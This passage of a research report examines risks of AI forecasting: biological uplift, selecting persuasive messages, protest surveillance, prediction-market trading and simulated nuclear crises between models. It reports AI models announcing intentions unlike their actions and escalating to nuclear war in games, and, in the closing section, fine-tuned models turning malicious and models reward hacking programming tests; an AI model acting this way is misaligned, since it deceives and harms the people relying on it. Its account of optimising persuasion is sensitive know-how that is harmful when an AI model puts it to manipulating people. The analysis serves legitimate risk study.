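Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models did seem to help people get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

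So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the trial, experts in the field and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with models would succeed, compared with 12% of the others. They greatly overestimated both the success rates and the effect of the models.

The trial ended in August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them will all improve. The trial also tested advice to novices, not predictions of experimental results, and as far as the trial reported, none of the models had been trained to forecast.

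Better prediction would probably help a skilled team more than a novice. Suppose a predictor raises the number of workable ideas in ten attempts from one to three. A novice who carries out 5% of experiments correctly would go from 0.05 expected successes to 0.15, and would still probably fail. A skilled team that carries out 80% correctly would go from 0.8 to 2.4. The predictor triples both figures, but only the skilled team could then expect to succeed. The main concern is therefore states and other well-equipped organisations, which the trial did not study. They might also have records of their own experiments, and records of this kind improved predictions most in AI research.

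The *SciPredict* results suggest that the general models of 2025 would have been poor guides even for a skilled team, since they were wrong about three quarters of the time or more and couldn't identify which of their predictions were wrong. That could change with newer models or with training on biological results. Developers of general forecasters can leave laboratory experiments out of their training questions with little loss of accuracy on elections or markets. This is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee, because Mule and colleagues' model improved in fields that its training didn't cover.

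## Predicting people: persuasion, manipulation and surveillance

A developer can leave laboratory experiments out of the training questions, but not human behaviour. Elections, strikes and share prices all depend on how people respond to events, so a model that learns to forecast the news probably learns something about how people behave. Someone could use that knowledge to manipulate or control people.

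### How a predictor becomes a tool of influence

Someone who wants to change opinions can have a language model write many messages, ask a predictor how strongly each would affect the audience, and send only the best one. Compared with sending one of the messages at random, the

expected gain = r × σ × E[max of k standard normals].

Here k is the number of messages, σ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. The last factor is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winning message's predicted effect is that many standard deviations above the mean, and its true effect is r times as many.

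The table assumes that σ is 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| Messages (k) | Expected maximum | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.2 points | 5.2 points |

With ten messages, raising the predictor's r from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about one point. Keeping r at 0.5 and writing 100 messages instead of ten adds about as much, and language models can write the extra messages at almost no cost.

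The formula assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, that the messages are not just rewordings of one idea, and that the predictor works as well on extreme messages as on ordinary ones. It also assumes that the audience responds like the people on whom r was measured. As with choosing experiments, discrimination matters more here than calibration, because only the ranking affects which message is picked. A predictor that doubles every effect still picks the same message.

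A sender can also test messages on real people. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, showing each message to 500 people gives an r of about 0.87. Large advertisers and online platforms run such tests routinely, so a predictor would save them some money but wouldn't improve their choices much. It would help more where testing is too expensive or would expose the sender, as it might for a fraudster or a covert political campaign.

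### How well models predict experiments on people

GPT-4, a general model from 2023, could already predict many experimental effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such people would answer after seeing each message, then compared the simulated groups' answers to predict the effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

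*Nature* published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. It also did well on studies that weren't public by its training cutoff, so it can't have relied only on remembered results. It overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, but that doesn't change their ranking.

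The correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well GPT-4 could choose between messages on a single topic, because it pools experiments on many topics. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points across the archive but only 2 points among messages on one topic. If the model's errors are equally large, the correlation within the topic falls to about 0.63. Choosing the best of ten messages then gains 1.9 points, instead of the 2.6 that a correlation of 0.85 would give. Megastudies, which test many interventions at once, are closer to what a campaign does. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled experts.

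The researchers also tested for misuse by examining whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages might still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. Bickley therefore suggests safeguards against ranking and targeting harmful messages as well as writing them.

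Such safeguards would be hard to design. Health agencies have good reasons to ask a model to rank 20 posts by how much they would raise vaccination, but someone who wanted to lower vaccination could ask the same question and use the posts at the bottom of the list.

Newer models predict the size of effects better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments. The models forecast results that first became public after their training data ended, and they could not search the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers.

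Actual effects rose by about 0.86 units for each one-unit increase in Astra's forecasts, so Astra exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. Astra forecast effects directly instead of simulating respondents, which may explain part of the difference. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict. By contrast, when Sehwag and colleagues tested models on natural science, the models' confidence didn't show which predictions were reliable, so prediction may now be more useful for experiments on people than for those on cells or chemicals.

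General models made these gains without being trained to forecast. On the same 21 papers, mean squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, 0.023 for GPT-5.5 and 0.021 for Astra. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger jump between earlier models. The correlation between forecasts and the actual effects in one large experiment was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

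### Where the predictions fail

The results are worse for behaviour than for opinions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment covering 62 countries and 11 interventions. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of ordinary regression models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were wrong by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the regressions.

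The errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change and environmental action had a correlation of only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulated data, depending on the prompt. The simulated data seem to greatly overstate how much people act on their beliefs. A campaign that wants people to vote or give money would therefore get worse advice than one that only wants them to agree. However, Li and Ji used small, older models, and Vivalt's results suggest that the leading models of 2026 would do better.

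Models are also less accurate on sensitive topics and on differences between people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, though the model's training data may have included some of the results. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are subjects political manipulators often focus on.

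The paper *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Someone tailoring messages needs to predict interactions, because a message that works on anxious people may fail on confident ones. Imitating a particular person is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which "digital twins", AI imitations of particular people, did not reproduce those people's views. Models are therefore more reliable for choosing one message for a large audience than for identifying one person's vulnerabilities.

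### Training a model on human responses

Some researchers have trained models specifically to predict people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. Even a critical paper, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), says that Centaur does remarkably well on its creators' test of how well it predicts human behaviour.

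Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but it does little to reduce the risk of manipulation, since a manipulator who has correct predictions doesn't need a theory of the mind.

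A more practical objection is that models trained on past experiments may fail in new conditions. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models predicting behaviour from descriptions of experiments often learn accidental patterns. In new conditions, their predictions can be far off or even reverse the true relationship. A campaign relying on such a model could choose the message that most harms its cause.

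In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers on studies that weren't in its training data. This is better evidence about predicting responses than about influencing people, because Li and Ji found that realistic simulated answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of an experiment's effects.

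Neither project trained its models on future events. The projects that did, including those of Turtel, Chandak and Mantic, reported no tests of persuasion or of predicting experiments on people. There is reason to doubt that such training would make a model much better at persuasion, because which message will work is a causal question, and those projects did not train on causal questions. Someone who wanted a better tool of influence would do better to train on human responses, such as those Kolluri and colleagues took from open-source experiments.

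### Persuasion in conversation

AI systems that were not trained to forecast can already persuade people better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 steered only by prompts. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the human persuaders' effect relative to a non-political chat.

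| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

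The AI's lead came mostly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

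These results suggest that the AI didn't win by understanding its listeners better than the debaters did. Selecting the best message from ten might add another point or two, but a campaign would gain more by using an AI that can make a large number of factual claims in a conversation. False and accurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This counts against Finnveden's hope that AI will become better at persuading people of true things than of false ones.

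In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again 5–10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on new donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. So the results show that AI has a large advantage once a conversation has started, but not that it can easily swing an election.

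Access to such systems could strengthen rich companies, political campaigns and governments, as well as the AI suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations. They didn't publish most of their transcripts, partly because others could train persuasion models on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect. Such training would follow the same steps as forecasting training, with a change of opinion as the outcome, and seems a much more direct route to manipulation.

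### Companies and their customers

A company can profit from predicting a customer's mistakes better than the customer can. A free trial might be worth £10 to a customer but cost her £60 if she forgets to cancel. She thinks she has a 10% chance of forgetting, so she expects an average charge of £6 and accepts. If her real chance is 40%, the average charge is £24, which leaves her £14 worse off on average. A company that could identify forgetful customers would make the offer mainly to them.

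Companies have an advantage because they can compare each customer with millions of others, while a customer knows mostly her own history. It is less clear how much language models add. Stanford University (2025) quotes a researcher, Meister, who finds that models given a few of a person's answers predict her opinions better than her preferences. For example, someone who dislikes self-driving cars probably dislikes other technology, but someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. A large shop with detailed purchase records may already predict its customers better than such a model. The models would probably help most with new products and with small companies with little data of their own.

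The forecast that lets the company exploit this customer could also protect her. If her own AI assistant told her that people like her forget to cancel 40% of the time, she could refuse the offer or set a reminder. Assistants could give similar warnings about loans, gambling sites or manipulative messages.

Such warnings have drawbacks too. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 offers, of which 50 would harm the customer. It catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only about 30% of its warnings are right, so the customer may start ignoring them all. If the assistant warned only when it was very sure, it would miss more of the harmful offers. It also needs to know a lot about the customer's habits and weaknesses, which is information a manipulator would want to steal or buy. And a company that runs the assistant and sells its own products may prefer to warn the customer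 about its rivals.

It would also be hard to learn whether the warnings work, just as a regulator can't check a forecast after stopping an AI release. The assistant's developer could withhold some warnings at random and compare the results, but that would mean letting some customers come to harm. None of the studies of prediction and persuasion above tested such an assistant, so this benefit is as speculative as many of the harms.

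Public bodies can also use message selection defensively. A health agency gains as much from choosing the best of ten honest messages as an opponent does from choosing the best of ten lies. An online platform could use the same predictor to decide which harmful posts its staff should review first. These uses are easier to check than personal warnings, because the agency can test the messages it chooses on volunteers before sending them.

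### Protest, crime and dissent

A model trained to forecast has to generalize less to help with surveillance than to help with persuasion, because "Will more than 10,000 people protest in the capital by Friday?" is already an ordinary forecasting question. A government could use the answer against its opponents. Tests for side effects of the training would not reveal this danger, because it comes from misuse of the skill the training is meant to teach.

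Governments wanted these forecasts long before language models could provide them. *"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014) describes a system that forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries from tweets, news, blogs and economic data. The system ran continuously from November 2012, and an independent team evaluated its forecasts. It did better than forecasts based only on past rates of unrest, and it predicted the rise and fall of protests in Brazil in June 2013.

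Governments can use the same forecast of a protest to protect people or to repress them. If a city expects 20,000 protesters on Saturday, it can send ambulances, reroute buses and keep rival groups apart. A repressive government can close the roads, cut off mobile internet or arrest the organisers on Friday. Protecting the crowd usually requires only the time, place and size of the protest, but arresting the organisers requires their names. A forecasting service that refuses questions about private individuals would therefore block some of the worst uses with little harm to public safety, though it would not stop a government from closing the roads.

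Forecasts of individual crimes have a worse record. The Markup, an American news organisation, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime at a particular place and time. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported, a success rate below 0.5%. This made the predictions nearly useless for directing patrols, although they may still have been better than chance, since crime at any particular place and hour is rare. When police patrol where crime is predicted, they may also record more of it simply because they are there to see it, and those records can bias later predictions.

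Predictions about individual people have the same problem with rare events, and their errors can deprive people of their freedom. Imagine a city of one million people in which 100 are planning violence. A system flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,100 people, and more than 99% of them are innocent. If the city sends a social worker to everyone flagged, the errors waste money and may cause offence. Detaining everyone flagged would imprison about 10,000 innocent people along with the 90 who were planning violence.

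A repressive government may not mind false alarms. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines a police app connected to a mass-surveillance system in Xinjiang. The system drew on far more than public data and flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or rarely talking to neighbours. Police sent some of those flagged to detention camps. False alarms on this scale can even help such a government, because people who don't know what will attract suspicion may avoid anything that looks like dissent.

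Inaccuracy therefore gives people little protection from surveillance. Better forecasts could spare many of the people whom a bad system flags by mistake, which is a clear gain if the police are honest. A repressive government might also imprison fewer bystanders, but better forecasts would help it find the real organisers of a peaceful movement and destroy the opposition.

These systems show how organisations use such predictions, but none was a language model trained to forecast, so they don't show what that training would add. A language model could read local posts in many languages and answer questions about any town at low cost, which would allow governments that can't build their own systems to carry out this kind of surveillance. General models with search tools can already do much of this. Forecasting training might make their predictions of unrest more accurate, and developers can't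 easily leave questions about unrest out of training without weakening the model's warnings of riots, coups and famine.

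## Advantage over rivals: markets, intelligence and war

A trader's forecast is worth money only while other traders lack it, whereas a famine warning is just as useful to one relief agency when every other agency has it too. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 50%. A buyer who knows the probability earns 10 cents per contract on average, before fees. Once other traders know it too, they bid the price up to 50 cents and the profit disappears. Forecasts of an enemy's moves can lose their value in a similar way, because an enemy who learns of the forecast can do something else.

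Competition also makes small gains in accuracy more valuable. A slightly better forecast would rarely change a vaccination plan, but a trader who is slightly more accurate than everyone else can take most of the profit.

### Accuracy and profit

Buying a contract that pays 1 if an event happens earns p − m on average, where p is the event's true probability and m is the contract's price. Profit therefore depends on where a forecaster disagrees with the market, and a better Brier score may not lead to profit. For example, a forecaster who always agrees with an accurate market price has a good Brier score but earns nothing.

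A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and the event's true probability is 50%. A forecaster that gives the event an 80% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the market price's 0.26. But it still buys the contract and earns 10 cents on average, the same as someone who knew the true probability.

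Turtel and colleagues simulated bets by their trained 14B model on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The model bet one share on every question, paying the last quoted price plus one cent for fees and other trading costs. Its Brier score was 0.190, worse than the market prices' 0.151, yet it made a simulated profit of $52 on bets costing $433. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model did no better than chance on questions where the market was confident.

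The result is useful because few trading tests involve a model trained to forecast, but the simulation probably overstated profits, since a real buyer might have found nobody willing to sell at the last quoted price. Every model in the test made money, including the untrained one, and OpenAI's o1 made $39. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the trained model's profit, but it may explain its lead over o1.

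Even a trader with accurate forecasts can lose money by betting too much. Suppose she repeatedly buys 40-cent contracts that each have a 50% chance of paying $1. If she stakes half her money each time, a win multiplies her total by 1.75 and a loss halves it, so a win and a loss together leave her with 87.5% of what she had. If she stakes a tenth each time, a win and a loss leave her 3.5% richer. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates betting skill from forecasting skill by replaying past Polymarket decisions under five rules for choosing and sizing bets, with the same forecasts and prices each time, so any difference in profit comes from the rule. However, only 44 decisions were suitable for trading, too few to rank the rules reliably.

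In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed trading on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, and found that fees and losing contracts can make an agent unprofitable if it ignores trading costs.

### Results with real money

General models have done badly when trading on their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could choose from every market on the site, they lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks, though one never traded. Models that did more research did no better. The models had only simple tools, so these losses are weak evidence about specialised systems.

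Results also vary widely between models. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test with shares and cryptocurrencies, some agents made money but none was consistently best. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% to +21.9%, depending on which model it used.

Specialised systems have reportedly made profits. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch had gained 6% on Kalshi since June, starting with $100,000, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

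The second figure comes from a bettor singled out for winning. With fair prices and no fees, any betting strategy would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times. Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users, and if a million of them bet with that aim, about 18 could succeed by luck alone. Few people bet that way, so skill probably played a part, but a full record of the bets would be much better evidence of skill than the final total.

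Profits from AI trading do not necessarily come from better forecasts. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the AI systems making money on Polymarket mostly do so by offering to buy and sell at slightly different prices, exploiting inconsistent prices, or reacting to news before anyone else. These methods depend on speed and good software. Training a model to code might therefore increase trading profits more than training it to forecast, which would support the claim that forecasting training is relatively safe with respect to this particular harm.

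| Evidence | Result | Real money? | Trained to forecast? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | over +10% | No | Yes | Assumes a seller at the last quoted price |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | −16% to −31% | Yes | No | Six general models, one short period |
| FutureSearch on Kalshi | +6% since June 2026 | Yes | Not disclosed | Self-reported, about three months |
| Preseen developer on Kalshi | $35 to $1.94 million | Yes | Not disclosed | One exceptional winner |

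FutureSearch also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Schwarz says the company published its share rankings in August 2025, which makes it harder to pick out only the successes afterwards. He also says the company has made hundreds of trades on prediction markets, where its profits still fluctuate wildly.

Public reports could also understate what AI traders earn. Schwarz, who has spoken to several hedge funds, doubts that outsiders would find out if one of them had a profitable forecaster. Funds have no reason to publish a method that stops working once others copy it.

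Market depth, the amount people can trade without moving the price much, limits these profits. Suppose the price of the 40-cent contract rises by one cent for every 1,000 contracts a trader buys. After she buys 10,000, the price reaches 50 cents, which matches the true probability of 50%, and she should stop. She has paid 45 cents per contract on average, so her expected profit is $500, however much money she started with. The Preseen developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were arriving.

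### Who pays, and what prices gain

Before fees, every dollar one trader wins on an event contract comes from another trader. Casual bettors are likely to lose money to the growing number of AI systems they trade against. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen told The Straits Times that such systems would soon dominate prediction markets and leave little profit for ordinary investors. Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly trading on these markets rose from just over $2 billion in August 2025 to $22.2 billion in February 2026.

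In return, the public gets more accurate prices. The trader who buys until the price reaches 50 cents has in effect published her forecast, and a shipping company can use it without betting. Astral Codex Ten predicts that cheap AI labour will make markets practical for many more questions, and that markets will show which AI to trust when AI forecasts disagree. But if most traders use the same few models, they may make the same mistakes, and a price that appears to combine hundreds of opinions may reflect only a few.

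Some trading gains bring almost no public benefit. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge within 300 seconds whether breaking news would make Bitcoin's price more volatile. Reaching the right price five minutes earlier transfers money to the fastest trader but rarely helps anyone prepare for the event.

Traders can also profit by cheating. Someone who has bet on an event may try to cause it, or spread false news that moves the price. Astral Codex Ten mentions traders who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have made the traders lose their bets, though such cases seem rare. Forecasting systems that use market prices would pass the distorted prices' errors on to their users.

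In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, publicised two cases of cheating that the exchange Kalshi had punished, described in Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026). A candidate for governor of California had bet on his own race, and a video editor had bet on the contents of a YouTube channel's unreleased videos. Kalshi noticed the editor because of an almost perfect record on long-odds bets. A very good AI forecaster could also win suspiciously often, so exchanges may find it harder to tell skill from inside information.

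The CFTC brought its first insider-trading case over event contracts in April. According to The National Law Review's *Insider Predicting?*, a US soldier allegedly traded on classified knowledge of the operation to capture Venezuela's former president. Such bets can cheat other traders, and they can also endanger an operation, because the target's government could notice if a bet moves the price. An AI system that watches thousands of markets would make these price moves easier to spot.

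In June, the CFTC (2026) proposed clearer rules for deciding which contracts are against the public interest. According to PYMNTS, the proposal covers terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful conduct. Exchanges must already avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate (Mondaq, *CFTC Regulatory Developments On Prediction Markets And Event Contracts*). On December 3, the CFTC proposed marketing and incentive rules to protect ordinary investors (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*).

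These measures mostly concern cheating, the kinds of bets allowed, and how exchanges attract customers. An AI system that uses only public information and forecasts better than its rivals breaks none of the rules on inside information, and casual bettors will still lose money to it.

### Forecasting an opponent's moves

For governments, the rival is another state and the stakes can be much higher. Tests on real crises are scarce, but Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how models forecast each other's moves in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Payne scored actions on a scale hidden from the models, on which using tactical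 nuclear weapons counted as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude won all six of its games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. The 12-point difference in accuracy between Claude and GPT-5.2 can't explain such different results. GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

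Deadlines reversed the pattern. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games, mainly by escalating suddenly when it would otherwise have lost. Its rivals had based their forecasts on its earlier restraint. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise conventional forces on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

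Past conduct is a weak guide to an opponent who behaves differently when the stakes change, or who builds a reputation to exploit it. Training on thousands of ordinary news questions might do little to help a model predict such opponents, since few of those questions involve someone trying to mislead the forecaster. Payne's study could not test this because it used general models. It also included only 21 games. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference between them.

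General models also have trouble with politicians' motives. Schwarz says FutureSearch compared its best forecaster with a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the agent missed considerations a human expert would notice, such as that a president may need a bill to pass before a conference to avoid embarrassment. FutureSearch sells the system that did better, but the weakness is plausible and would matter to an intelligence agency.

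Little is publicly known about which AI forecasting systems governments use. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government but does not say on what. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring AI for analysis and contingency planning. Agencies have as much reason as hedge funds to hide a system that works, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

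### Preventing wars and choosing when to start them

Better forecasts could stop a government from starting a war because it overestimates its chances. Suppose a government would lose four times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%. If its generals put the chance at 90% when it is really 60%, the government attacks, though a well-calibrated forecast would have stopped it.

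But suppose the government already knows that an attack has, on average, a 60% chance of success. A forecaster that can identify the one month in four when the chance is 85% gives it a new reason to attack. Better discrimination makes this war possible, even though better calibration would prevent the one in the previous example. Forecasting training so far seems to have mainly improved calibration, which is mildly reassuring, but a government planning an attack would look for the system with the best discrimination.

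The same reasoning applies to a seizure of power. Plotters need to know which army units would obey them and when the capital is least defended. A system given only news reports would predict both poorly, but a president who wants to stay in office illegally could also give it personnel files and intercepted messages. Forecasting may therefore help people already in power more than outsiders, whether they want to prevent a coup or carry one out.

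Early warning of an attack gives the defender time to prepare, but the preparations can look threatening. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive moves for preparations to strike first, and de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral of escalation but still chose a large nuclear campaign, so foreseeing a danger did not reliably lead to restraint.

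Whether forecasts prevent a war can also depend on who has them. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. Each side would suffer losses of 10 in a war, and the winner would take all the territory. A's true chance of winning is 70%, but without good forecasts, A thinks it is 80% and B thinks it is 40%. A will accept any settlement worth at least its expected net gain from war, and B will offer at most what it expects to lose by fighting.

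| Who has the accurate forecast | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 50 | No |
| A only | 60 | 50 | No |
| B only | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Both | 60 | 80 | Yes |

This supports the hope that shared forecasts prevent wars of miscalculation, but it also shows why giving a forecast to only one side may not help. If only A has the forecast, A can tell B that A would probably win, but B will suspect a bluff. A may also be unable to prove its case without revealing the weakness it plans to exploit.

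Surprise makes unequal access more dangerous. If a secret forecast lets A choose a day when its chance of winning is 95%, A will accept no less than 85. B, which knows only the usual 70%, will offer at most 80, so A attacks. A can't reveal the forecast to get a better offer, because B would then strengthen its defences on that day. A stronger country with better forecasts could therefore start a war that isn't caused by either side's overconfidence.

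Payne's games give little support to either side of this argument. No model made even a minimal concession, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. These results weaken the hope that models which predict each other fairly well will settle. But every game ended with a winner, and that format may have discouraged compromise. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. In at least one of those scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may just have been following the prompt.

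### Who should have access

Veselovsky told The Straits Times that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. Wide access reduces the dangers that arise when one side forecasts better than the other. If both sides in a dispute have equally good forecasts, neither can easily exploit the other's mistakes, and they are more likely to agree on who would win. Ordinary investors with good AI forecasters would also lose less to hedge funds.

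Other dangers grow with wide access. A terrorist group could use a forecaster to find the least protected target even if its victims had one just as good. A sensible policy might therefore be to allow wide access for most questions but have models refuse to help with choosing when to use violence, locating troops or predicting whether particular officers would join a coup. These refusals would restrain small groups more than states, which can build their own systems.

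Restricting forecasting systems altogether would be difficult. One person built the winning Metaculus Cup bot for a couple of thousand dollars, and anyone can ask a general model for a probability. Private data is easier to restrict. Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets, and intelligence agencies have secrets that companies cannot buy. Equal access to the software would therefore still leave large differences in forecasting ability.

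AI companies could also gain an advantage over governments. Schwarz imagines a company asking its own model which concession would make an official back down within three days. He has no evidence that any company does this. If one did, it could keep its best forecasting model private and sell a weaker version, and the officials it was negotiating with could not easily find out.

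## Whether the training changes what a model tries to do

Most of the harms described so far come from people using a model's forecasts against others, but forecasting training could also make a model more dangerous by changing its conduct. For example, the training could weaken the model's refusals or reward forecasts that influence events. Turtel, Chandak and Mantic did not report tests of refusals or deception in their projects, so the evidence below comes mostly from models trained for other purposes and from mathematics.

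### Conduct after narrow training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo some of that, even when the new training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model, on ordinary collections of helpful answers. Both then complied with more harmful requests.

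Training a model to behave badly in one field can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent bad intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than its flaws.

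Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training much smaller models on harmful medical advice and other bad advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after a model learned to cheat on programming tests, it also behaved worse on unrelated tasks.

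Forecasting training on clean data rewards honest probabilities, so it doesn't much resemble the insecure-code experiment. If the habit of honesty spreads to other tasks, it should make a model more candid. Chandak and colleagues' results fit this, since their trained model became better at judging its own answers to science and general knowledge questions.

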